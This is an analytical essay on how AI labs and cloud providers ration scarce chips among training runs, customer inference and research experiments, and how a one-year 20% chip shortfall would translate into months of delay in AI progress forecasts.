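In March 2026 Google told Meta that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted. The restrictions delayed some of Meta's AI projects and were still in place in late June, according to a *Financial Times* report that Nusca (2026) describes in *Google*. Meta encouraged its staff to use AI more sparingly, both because of the limits and to save money.

Google limited how much Meta and other customers could buy. If it had rationed purely by price, it would have charged more until they wanted no more than it could supply. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, so this is good evidence that being able to pay isn't always enough. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April that "our cloud revenue would have been higher" if the company had been able to meet demand.

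This case is limited evidence because Meta was asking to use Gemini models, not for chips it could train on, and Nusca doesn't say whether Meta offered to pay more. Google might also have been less willing to help a competitor, although Enterprise DNA reports similar limits for other business customers. Mark Zuckerberg's refusal to sell computing power to Anthropic is a clearer case of a chip owner turning away a leading lab, but his reasons aren't known.

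DeepMind's researchers have also had to compete for TPUs that Google was selling to Anthropic and Meta, according to The Next Web's summary of a Bloomberg report. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued that managers' seniority decided who got chips inside Google, while outside customers got theirs through commercial contracts. An experiment could therefore have to wait even if it was worth more than the rent Google would earn on the same chips.

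In August Google replaced DeepMind's day-to-day leadership. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026), as summarized by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reported that Google Cloud executives expected less conflict over TPUs under the new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kan and colleagues concluded that Cloud had won the internal fight and that DeepMind no longer had any chance of catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote before the release of Gemini 4, which put Google back among the developers of the strongest public models.

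Pichai gave a different account in an October podcast interview, reported in EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*. He said DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on Google's computing power, even when this limits what Cloud can sell in the near term. As chief executive, he has an obvious reason to reassure people about Gemini, and he stated a priority without giving numbers.

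Pichai and SemiAnalysis could both be partly right, because Google can give DeepMind first claim only on chips it hasn't promised to someone else. Kan and colleagues estimate that Google is selling more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, in addition to those it rents out. They see no way for Google to take this capacity back for DeepMind. Meta and SpaceX, by contrast, have rented out spare computing power on terms that let them reclaim it for their own researchers.

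If TPU production fell 20% short and Google still gave Anthropic its full fifth of planned output, Google would have 25% fewer TPUs than planned for everything else. DeepMind could still get all of its planned chips, but only if Google's products and other tenants together lost more than 25% of theirs.

### Labs inside a hyperscaler and labs that rent

In a sudden shortage lasting a year, DeepMind is probably better protected than OpenAI or Anthropic, if Google keeps to the priority Pichai described. DeepMind doesn't have to outbid anyone for the chips Google already controls. Google uses mostly TPUs internally and can move them between uses, so DeepMind could get computing power from Search or YouTube without waiting for a new data centre. Meta's lab could similarly get computing power from Meta's recommender systems.

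DeepMind has no contract that its parent company can't change. If Google's managers thought the chips would earn more elsewhere, they could shrink DeepMind's share even in a year when Google got every chip it ordered. A lease protects Anthropic from such a decision for as long as the lease lasts and Anthropic can pay. The protection is strongest for machines that are already running, and some leases, such as the Colossus 1 deal with its 90 days' notice, are much weaker than others.

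Leases on machines already in use do little to protect a lab's growth, though. In the running example, even if every existing lease held, three quarters of the computing power OpenAI and Anthropic wanted by the end of the year would depend on new deliveries. A cloud company that is short of chips may deliver late, and whether a lab can insist on being served first depends on contract terms that outsiders rarely see.

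Renting from several cloud companies helps a lab if only one of them is short of chips or unwilling to supply them. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so a fault in one design wouldn't stop all its deliveries. OpenAI has also added Google and Amazon as suppliers, but it still relies mostly on Nvidia. Neither lab can avoid an HBM shortage this way, because all three kinds of chip need HBM.

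## Training against inference and experiments inside a lab

When a lab gets fewer chips than it planned for, its managers have to choose whether to take chips from customers, from researchers' experiments or from the final training run. The argument that the largest runs escape a shortage assumes that managers will spare the final run. They probably can, because final runs have used a small part of the labs' computing power, but it's less clear that they would always want to.

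### How labs have divided their computing power

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), the best-known breakdown, reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final runs of models that OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's whole cloud bill was $6.8 billion, which leaves a little under $2 billion for inference. Final runs made up about 7% of the cloud bill.

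Denain and Wu made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the cost of each final run as

cost = operations needed ÷ (chip's peak operations per hour × utilisation) × rent per chip-hour

where utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. They assumed a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Final runs came to 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the company's video models, its share drops to about 12%.

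Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to press reports, and Epoch AI treated this as all of the company's research compute. Anthropic also reportedly had $4.5 billion of revenue and a gross margin of 40%. If the other 60% of revenue paid for serving customers, inference cost $2.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference.

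| Company and period | Research compute | Inference | Final runs as a share of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | just under $2 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | unknown |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

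For the two Chinese companies, the last column covers twelve months, while the other columns cover nine months for MiniMax and six for Z.ai. All of these figures are for past periods. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but has not published how it divides the money.

Anthropic's 2026 spending on compute and infrastructure is public only as a total that includes both research and inference. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, puts that total at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter.

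If inference had still cost 60% of revenue in the third quarter, it would have come to $10.2 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill, so the company's gross margin must have improved. At hypothetical gross margins of 60% and 80%, inference would have taken about 69% and 34% of the bill, respectively. Research could plausibly have taken anything from a third to two thirds.

### What a 20% loss does to everything else

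Suppose final runs use a share *f* of a lab's computing power, and the lab loses a fraction *L* of the total. If it protects the final runs completely, everything else falls by

*L* ÷ (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 7% and *L* at 20%, sparing the final run means cutting the other uses by 21.5%, only 1.5 percentage points more than if all uses were cut equally.

In the running example, if OpenAI and Anthropic outbid nobody, they end the year with only 15% less compute than planned, because they keep their older chips. To protect their final training runs, they would then have to cut all other uses of compute by about 16%.

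The cuts become much larger if a lab also wants to protect its customers or its experiments. The next table shows the effect of a 20% loss of total computing power under three choices. The size of the final runs in 2025 is unknown, so the figures for that year use an assumed 10% of research compute, which is close to OpenAI's share in 2024.

| What the lab protects | What it cuts | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
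|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | Everything else | 22% | 21% | 21% |
| Final runs and inference | Other research | 30% | 37% | 44% |
| All research | Inference | 76% | 50% | 40% |

As inference grows, a lab that refuses to cut it during a chip shortage has to cut experiments more. To protect both inference for customers and final training runs, OpenAI would have had to cut its other research by 30% in 2024 and by 44% in 2025.

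The 7% figure is also an average over a year, and a final run doesn't last all year. If OpenAI had done all of its final training in three months, the runs would have used about 28% of its chips then. Losing 20% of its chips in those months would have cut everything else by 28% if the final runs kept all of theirs. OpenAI could still have made that cut, but customers and researchers would have noticed it more.

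A large run also needs many chips with fast connections between them. A late delivery to one new data centre could hold up the run even when the lab has enough chips in total. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The company could use this software to move customers' requests to scattered older machines and free a large site for training.

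### How long labs can keep moving chips into training

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in the labs' total computing power would soon slow. It thought labs could still increase the compute in their training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips.

The slowdown was supposed to come from investors' caution combined with longer construction times. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors would rather pay for a smaller increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next one. Each increase also takes longer to deliver than the last because it requires bigger projects.

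| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

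Epoch AI guessed that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. It acknowledged that builders can sometimes move much faster, as xAI did when it finished the first part of Colossus in 122 days.

Spending hasn't slowed as Epoch AI's article expected. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year at the time of the article, and its 2026 budget is about triple the previous year's. But the lead times for data centres and chip factories still matter in a sudden shortage. A lab can't get either within the year, so it has to protect its training run with chips that already exist.

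Labs could probably keep moving chips into training for more than one or two years. If compute in final runs grows fivefold a year and a lab's total compute grows by a factor of *G*, the final runs' share of the total is multiplied by 5 ÷ *G* each year. With *G* at 2.2, a share of 7% becomes 16% after one year, 36% after two and 82% after three. This fits Epoch AI's estimate fairly well.

However, the 2.2 measures dollars, while the fivefold growth measures arithmetic operations. Newer chips do more operations per dollar, and OpenAI's computing power grew at least fourfold in 2025. If *G* is 4, the share rises from 7% to only 9%, then 11%, then 14%.

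A 20% shortfall in new chips barely changes this. In the running example, the two labs planned to quadruple their computing power, and they would still multiply it by 3.4 without outbidding anyone. A final run five times larger than the last one would need 10% of the labs' compute instead of 9%. A lab could find the extra chips unless final runs have become a far bigger share of total compute since 2024.

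### Customers want the same chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. If both trends held, the ratio of demand to capacity would nearly triple every year.

To estimate supply, Epoch AI calculated how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model with published weights, then adjusted the results to match 111 real tests of a closely related model. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second. The low figure is for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, such as long coding sessions, and the high figure is for requests with 8,000.

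The demand figures are much rougher. The tenfold growth comes from Google's token counts and an outside estimate for all providers. Both count tokens from small, cheap models the same as tokens from large ones, and lower prices caused some of the growth. Epoch AI's estimate of demand for tokens from a large model ranges from 200 million to 4 billion a second, so in spring 2026 the existing chips may still have been enough for everything except the longest requests.

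Capacity has also grown faster than the May estimate suggests, at least for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. In November, Epoch AI found that capacity for agent inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' total arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If demand grew tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to capacity would still more than double each year.

A lab in this position can sell the output of almost any chip, so taking chips from customers is expensive. On the 2025 figures, Anthropic earned about $1.67 for every dollar it spent on inference, so moving $1 billion of compute from customers to research would have cost it around $1.7 billion in revenue at unchanged prices.

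That revenue also helps pay for the lab's bids in the chip market. Anthropic took in a little over $2 for each dollar it spent on compute of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, and $1.72 in the third. If it had cut off many customers to protect a training run, it would have had less money to bid for more chips.

Raising prices could avoid this. A lab that serves 20% fewer tokens at a 25% higher price keeps the same revenue and frees a fifth of its inference chips. Whether customers would pay depends partly on what rival labs charge. If only one lab is short of chips, its customers can go elsewhere. A shortage of HBM or packaging would affect most labs at once, so each could raise prices with less risk of losing customers.

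Labs haven't had that freedom so far. Nolan reports that even during its expensive third quarter, Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue compared with the previous quarter because new model versions cost less and some customers had negotiated discounts.

### Why inference depends so heavily on memory

A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole request at once. The chip fetches the model's weights (the numbers set by training) from HBM and uses them on thousands of tokens in parallel. The arithmetic takes much longer than the fetching.

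In the second stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the weights again, along with stored data about all the earlier text. It does very little arithmetic with this data, so it spends most of the time waiting for memory. Decoding speed is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which HBM can deliver data.

Epoch AI gives formulas for both stages on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Suppose 200 people each send a request of 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 tokens back. In theory the times are roughly:

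| Stage | Time for arithmetic | Time for moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the requests | 200 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Writing the answers | at most 100 milliseconds | 968 milliseconds |

Most of the 968 milliseconds is spent fetching the weights, which the chips do once per token for all 200 users together, so adding users makes the rack more efficient. Operators can also have the chips process new requests while generating answers to earlier ones, which uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. With more users and this overlap, arithmetic becomes the limit again at around 870 users per rack. Decoding is usually limited by bandwidth, but a busy and well-run inference service may be limited by arithmetic too.

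In conventional training, as in prefill, the model processes whole texts at once, so training depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth. It may therefore seem that an HBM shortage must hurt inference more than training.

Whether a shortage hurts inference more than training depends on how chip designers respond. If they make fewer accelerators, the lab can divide the loss between the two as it likes, because each missing chip could have done either job. Inference performance per chip falls more than training performance only if designers ship accelerators with less or slower memory.

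Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 76% more HBM, so the HBM in 100 H200s would be enough for 176 H100s. If logic dies and packaging were plentiful, Nvidia could respond to an HBM shortage by making more chips with less memory on each. Each chip would be worse at inference but nearly as good for conventional training.

In recent years, however, the total memory bandwidth of shipped AI chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, well above the 2.5-fold growth in their arithmetic capacity. A long HBM shortage would probably slow bandwidth growth, and inference capacity would then grow at a rate closer to that of arithmetic capacity.

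### How labs have rationed so far

The strongest evidence is about usage limits. Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits in early 2026 and gave customers incentives to work at other times. Axios reported that paying customers were running into limits and outages. When Anthropic introduced its peak-hour caps, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, which suggests that the two labs were not equally short of chips.

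Lowering the usage limit on a fixed monthly plan effectively raises the subscriber's price per token. Subscriptions brought in only 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Most of the rest came from customers who pay for what they use. Limiting those customers' usage immediately reduces sales, so a lab has good reason to restrict subscribers first.

Explicit price increases are harder to find. Labs have mostly kept the nominal prices of their main subscriptions and added more expensive plans, while the price of tokens bought directly has generally fallen.

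It's also hard to tell whether labs have moved people to cheaper models because of a shortage. Epoch AI has only forecast that everyday users will shift to smaller models while the largest ones go to valuable work such as coding. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for Sonnet 5.5, which gives customers a reason to choose the smaller model, but it would probably charge more for the larger one even if chips were plentiful, because larger models cost more to run.

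A GPU shortage has clearly delayed at least one release. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had run out of GPUs and would therefore offer GPT-4.5 to its $200-a-month subscribers first and to cheaper plans later. OpenAI had already finished training the model, so the shortage delayed inference and did not affect the final training run.

One unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. If that is right, customers and training runs share some chips, and Anthropic delays training when customers are busiest. This would let Anthropic get more use out of a limited number of chips, but a lab that always put training first wouldn't do it.

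Much of the remaining evidence is commentary. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim argued that Anthropic would probably suffer for having underestimated demand for compute. The article reports material that OpenAI, a direct competitor, was using to attract investors. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned that Anthropic might have to accept lower-quality compute. Neither claim shows how Anthropic divided its chips between customers and researchers.

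Amodei has indicated that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than buy too much compute, since a lab that overbuys could go bankrupt if demand falls short. He was talking about how many chips to buy, so this is only weak evidence about how he would divide them among training, inference and experiments.

The public record also makes it look as if labs always cut customers' usage before research, because millions of people see a usage limit and hardly anyone outside the lab sees a cancelled experiment. Anthropic may have cut research at the same time as it cut quotas, and nobody outside would necessarily know.

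### Whether the final run is the right thing to protect

The low share of final runs depends on Denain and Wu's narrow definition, which counts only the runs that produced released models. If a lab trains a very large model and decides not to release it, that run counts as other research, together with small experiments. Labs don't know in advance which large runs will succeed, so they may need to reserve far more than 7% of their compute for runs of that size.

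The final run now includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes long answers to many problems and receives a score for each. Training then makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Most of this text has to come from decoding, which needs memory bandwidth.

Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses only 5% to 20% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, compared with 15% to 35% for earlier stages of training. Their appendix gives a lower range, 1% to 10%. If utilisation is 10% instead of 25%, the same number of operations takes two and a half times as many chip-hours. A lab that did much of its training with reinforcement learning could not rely on chips with little memory, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could slow its final training run as well as inference for its customers.

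Labs also use inference for their own research. Coding agents write and run much of the software for experiments. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Those prices overstate what it costs OpenAI to produce the tokens.

This use started from a low base. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI estimates included about 1 million output tokens per person per day, or around 1 million a second for the whole company. The GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 6 billion output tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 on requests of that length, so Meta's staff would have needed roughly 0.02% of them. Frontier models probably need more compute per token than Kimi K2.6, but even at ten times as much the share would be only 0.2%.

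If staff use took 1% of a lab's chips and doubled every month, it would take 64% after six months unless the lab added more chips. Growth would have to slow well before then. Still, in a shortage lasting a year, staff use could grow from a negligible share of the lab's chips to one of the main uses competing for them.

Managers may be reluctant to restrict researchers' use of AI agents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's share prospectus that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI do more and more of the work of improving AI. In his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A lab that believes this might delay a final training run by a few weeks rather than take agents away from its researchers.

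Experiments are the easiest research to postpone, because no customer is waiting for them. But they determine how good the next final run will be. Researchers use them to find better algorithms and to check at small scale which ideas are worth trying in a large run. In its 2025 article, Epoch AI expected that if compute grew more slowly, labs would run fewer or smaller experiments, which would make new algorithms harder to find.

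The loss would probably hurt frontier labs most. A developer that is behind can skip some experiments by learning from published papers, rumours, or the outputs of better models. Denain and Wu suggest this may explain why MiniMax put a larger share of its research compute into final runs than OpenAI did. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and the share it put into final runs was close to OpenAI's, so three companies aren't enough to establish a pattern.

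If the explanation is right, a leading lab has less to gain from putting its final training run ahead of all other uses of its chips. A follower can put its remaining chips into a large run because other companies have already tested many of the ideas, but the leader has to run those tests itself.

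## From lost compute to months of delay

A shortage might let a leading lab complete its flagship run but leave it with less compute for experiments. To compare that loss with a forecast of AI progress, we have to convert it into a delay. Published timeline models are of limited help because they mostly take a forecast of compute as given and don't estimate who would lose compute if factories made fewer chips.

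### How timeline models take in compute

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how much computing power the leading company would have by multiplying two growth rates:

leader's growth = growth of the world's stock × growth of the leader's share = 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4-fold a year

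Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit world production. Dean also expected the leader's share to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% three years later, while smaller cloud companies got "somewhat crowded out". So the forecast already includes leading labs taking share from others in normal times. In 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold while the world's stock tripled, which roughly matches the factor of 1.5.

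Suppose a forecaster wants to add a year in which 20% of new chips don't arrive. The world's stock was due to grow from 1 to 2.25, but only 1.0 of the 1.25 new units ship, so it reaches 2.0. If the forecaster changes 2.25 to 2.0 and still multiplies the leader's share by 1.5, the leader's computing power grows 3.0-fold and ends the year 11% below plan, the same shortfall as the world's. This assumes no price rationing. If the leader outbid everyone else and stayed on plan, its share would grow by a factor of 1.69, from 5% to 8.4% instead of 7.5%.

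Keeping the 1.5 unchanged slightly favors the leader. If every buyer lost a fifth of its new chips, the leader would end the year 14% below plan, a larger shortfall than most buyers would have, because it was relying more on new chips.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model that the AI Futures Project adopted in December 2025 to replace its earlier one. The model's forecasts include when an automated coder, an AI that can do all of a leading lab's coding, will arrive. Its compute input is a series of amounts for the leading project. To test a fall in world chip output, a user must first decide how much the leading project's compute would fall as a result, which is what the price-rationing argument is about.

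The forecast is fairly sensitive to compute. The group's December model put a similar milestone about five years later than its April model did. About one of those years came from slower expected growth in the leader's compute and staff, and about another came from counting experiment compute as an input to research, where the April model had counted only labour. The December model also divides the project's compute among training, experiments and automated coders in fixed percentages, so the simulated lab can't protect its training run by cutting experiments.

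The group has since added a simulation of the leading model's training run, partly to test policies that would reduce the compute available for AI development, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). That should make it easier to test a chip shortage too. But the group hadn't revised its compute series since December 2025, although one of its forecasters had since become more optimistic about AI investment. The forecasts also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible. This excludes slowdowns imposed by governments, but it's unclear whether it also excludes accidental supply disruptions, such as a fire at a memory plant.

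Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that growth in world compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. It divides compute by region, not by lab, so it can't show price rationing between labs. But it does treat one buyer's gain as another's loss. If Europe tripled its share to 15%, the US share would fall by about nine percentage points, because chip production is already close to its maximum.

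### The delay from a one-year shortage

If progress depends on how much computing power a lab has running, a one-off loss delays it by

delay in years = ln(planned stock ÷ actual stock) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a lab whose compute quadruples every year, having a quarter of the planned amount means being a year behind, and having half means being six months behind.

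The table applies this to the running example, in which the world's stock was due to grow from 1 unit to 3, and the stock of OpenAI and Anthropic from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Who, and what happens | Planned stock | Actual stock | Delay at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 months |
| Two labs, with the same cut as everyone else | 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.4 months |
| Two labs, half protected | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.7 months |
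| Two labs, fully protected | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
| Everyone else, if the labs aren't protected | 2.2 | 1.92 | 1.6 months |
| Everyone else, if the labs are fully protected | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 months |

Outbidding other buyers can therefore shorten the two labs' delay by at most 1.4 months, and it lengthens everyone else's by about 0.8 months. Without protection, the labs lose a larger share of their compute than the world does (15% against 13%) but slightly less time, because they are growing faster and make up the loss sooner.

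If the labs had 20% less compute, the expected delay would be 1.9 months. The fall in shipments reduces their compute by less than that because they still have their older chips, which shortens the delay by half a month even without any bidding.

A buyer that planned for exponential growth and loses 20% of one year's new chips falls at most 20% of a year, or 2.4 months, behind. If chips arrived at an even pace, a buyer with 80% of them would end the year where it had planned to be after 80% of the year. With exponential growth, more of the chips arrive late in the year, so the buyer ends the year further along in its plan. At the 1.25-fold growth that Europe 2031 projects by 2031, the delay would be 2.2 months.

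If shipments return to plan after the shortage, the two labs remain 0.12 units short, but the delay shrinks to 0.3 months over the next year as their planned stock grows from 0.8 to 3.2. After another year, the delay is two or three days. If the accident also set back factory expansion, so that the labs' stock grew by its usual factor from a lower base, they would stay 1.4 months behind.

A lab can also train for longer instead of training a smaller model. The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, so a run on 20% fewer chips must last 25% longer to use the same compute. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits to compute growth, assumes that a frontier run takes about three and a half months, so having 20% fewer chips would add nearly four weeks. Running for longer makes up for the missing chips, so those weeks don't add to the 1.4 months,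 but they do delay the next run on those chips.

Delays of this size would be hard to notice in a timeline forecast. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that one AI Futures forecaster moved the median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within a few months.

### If growth stays slower

A lasting slowdown causes a much longer delay. If the two labs' compute grows threefold a year instead of fourfold, a 64-fold increase takes ln 64 ÷ ln 3, or 3.8 years, instead of the planned three. The labs reach it more than nine months late, and each further year of planned growth adds about three months to the delay.

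This could happen without an accident. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, so two labs that had been quadrupling their compute would slow to threefold growth if they stopped gaining share. Being able to take chips from other buyers could therefore help the labs avoid nine months of delay over three years of ordinary growth, compared with 1.4 months in a one-year shortage. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop when the labs can no longer gain share, because even flat spending would add chips for years and the chips would keep improving.

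Limited funding could slow growth further. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the compute of a frontier training system was growing about 3.55-fold a year, while its cost rose 2.35-fold. At that pace, a single system would cost around $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. If funding stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, at about 1.4-fold a year. The roughly 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat.

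### From compute growth to capability

The formula gives how much later a lab reaches a given amount of computing power. AI capability also depends on algorithms, which researchers improve partly by running experiments on the same chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines computing power and algorithms in its forecast.

The capability measure here is time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon of leading AI agents doubled about every seven months.

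The model has two equations. In the first, time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The second describes how algorithms improve when a lab spends an amount *E* of compute on experiments:

rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *λ* sets how much extra experiments help, and *β* sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that algorithms improve at a steady percentage rate only if *E*^*λ* grows as fast as *A*^*β*. In the long run, then,

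growth of *A* = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth of *E*

and the growth of the time horizon is

growth of *Y* = *γ* × [growth of *C* + (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth of *E*]

where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of extra training compute. Growth here means the logarithmic rate, so going from fourfold to twofold growth a year counts as halving it.

Whitfill and colleagues then noted that time horizons and OpenAI's total research compute had each grown at a constant rate. If training and experiments each take a constant share of that compute, these trends imply that *γ* is constant too. Time-horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth also halves time-horizon growth.

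To test whether *γ* is constant, they needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. They used two model families with published weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

On logarithmic scales, the 30 data points lay close to parallel lines, whose shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each group. The trend flattened a little for the largest models, probably in part because Meta had trained its small and large models on the same amount of text, which isn't the most efficient use of compute for every size. After a correction for this, the shared slope explained 95% of the variation. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute gave a time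 horizon 2.8 times as long.

The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under that projection, AI agents would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the past trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed further because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows. If the flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen lines is real, the delays would be longer, and the one-week milestone at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

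Newer evidence has made these dates less reliable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* noted at the end of 2025 that time horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, much faster than the seven-month trend behind the forecast. OpenAI has also made far larger compute commitments since the forecast, so the slowdown may come later than projected.

The proportionality rests on the strong assumption that experiment compute, not the work of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. The historical data can't confirm this because OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6-fold a year, and trends alone can't show which of several steadily growing inputs drove the result. The Llama and Qwen test can't confirm it either, because it holds algorithms fixed.

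### Protecting training but not experiments

The simple result also requires training and experiments to grow together. This condition fails when a lab protects its final run at the expense of experiments, so the version of the equation with separate terms for *C* and *E* applies instead.

Suppose that training compute keeps growing fourfold a year while experiment compute grows only threefold, and that the two terms count equally (*λ* ÷ *β* = 1). This weighting is an illustration. Progress that should have taken three years then takes

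3 × (ln 4 + ln 4) ÷ (ln 4 + ln 3) ≈ 3.35 years

If both had slowed to threefold growth, it would have taken 3.8. Protecting training therefore removes only a little over half the delay. The lab could probably do this, since training's share of its research compute would grow from a tenth to about a fifth over three years.

If researchers' labour also improves algorithms and carries two thirds of the weight, experiment compute gets a weight of only about 0.31, against 1 for training. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for *λ* ÷ *β* at OpenAI, but it applies to this version of the model, so it doesn't justify equal weights. The table compares the equal-weights version with this one over the same three years, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year in the version that includes labour.

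| What slows from fourfold to threefold growth | Delay with equal weights | Delay with labour included |
|---|---|---|
| Training and experiments | 9.4 months | 7.8 months |
| Training only | 4.2 months | 5.7 months |
| Experiments only | 4.2 months | 1.6 months |

With labour included, a lab that protects training avoids about 80% of the delay. The case for protecting the final run is therefore much stronger if people limit algorithmic progress than if experiments do. Whitfill and colleagues' main result still mostly holds, since halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%.

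The analysis so far applies to steady growth. To model a one-year shortage, we have to go back to the equation for how algorithms improve. With *λ* and *β* both set to 1, the quality of algorithms depends on all the experiment compute a lab has ever used. At the end of the shortage year, the two labs have 15% fewer chips than planned, but their cumulative experiment compute is only about 8% below plan, because it includes compute from earlier experiments.

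Training compute and algorithms together are then about 1.1 months behind plan. If the labs protect their final runs and cut only experiments, the delay is 0.4 months. A year later, with shipments back to normal, the delay is 0.5 months if the labs didn't protect their final runs and still about 0.4 if they did. Protecting the final runs helps most with the models a lab is about to release, and the lost experiments take longer to make up.

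It is uncertain how quickly a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress. With *λ* at 1 and compute previously growing fourfold, the equation implies that a lab's algorithmic progress would fall to half its pace about nine months after the lab stopped adding chips. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that this would take two or three years even if labs also stopped hiring, partly because they would learn to use their existing staff and chips better. If that guess is closer, a one-year shortage would slow research less at first than the equation implies.

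### If AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research could make progress depend less on new chips. In the extreme case, which Whitfill and colleagues exclude by assumption, these systems would improve algorithms so quickly that capabilities kept accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. A shortage could delay the start of this acceleration but would matter much less after that.

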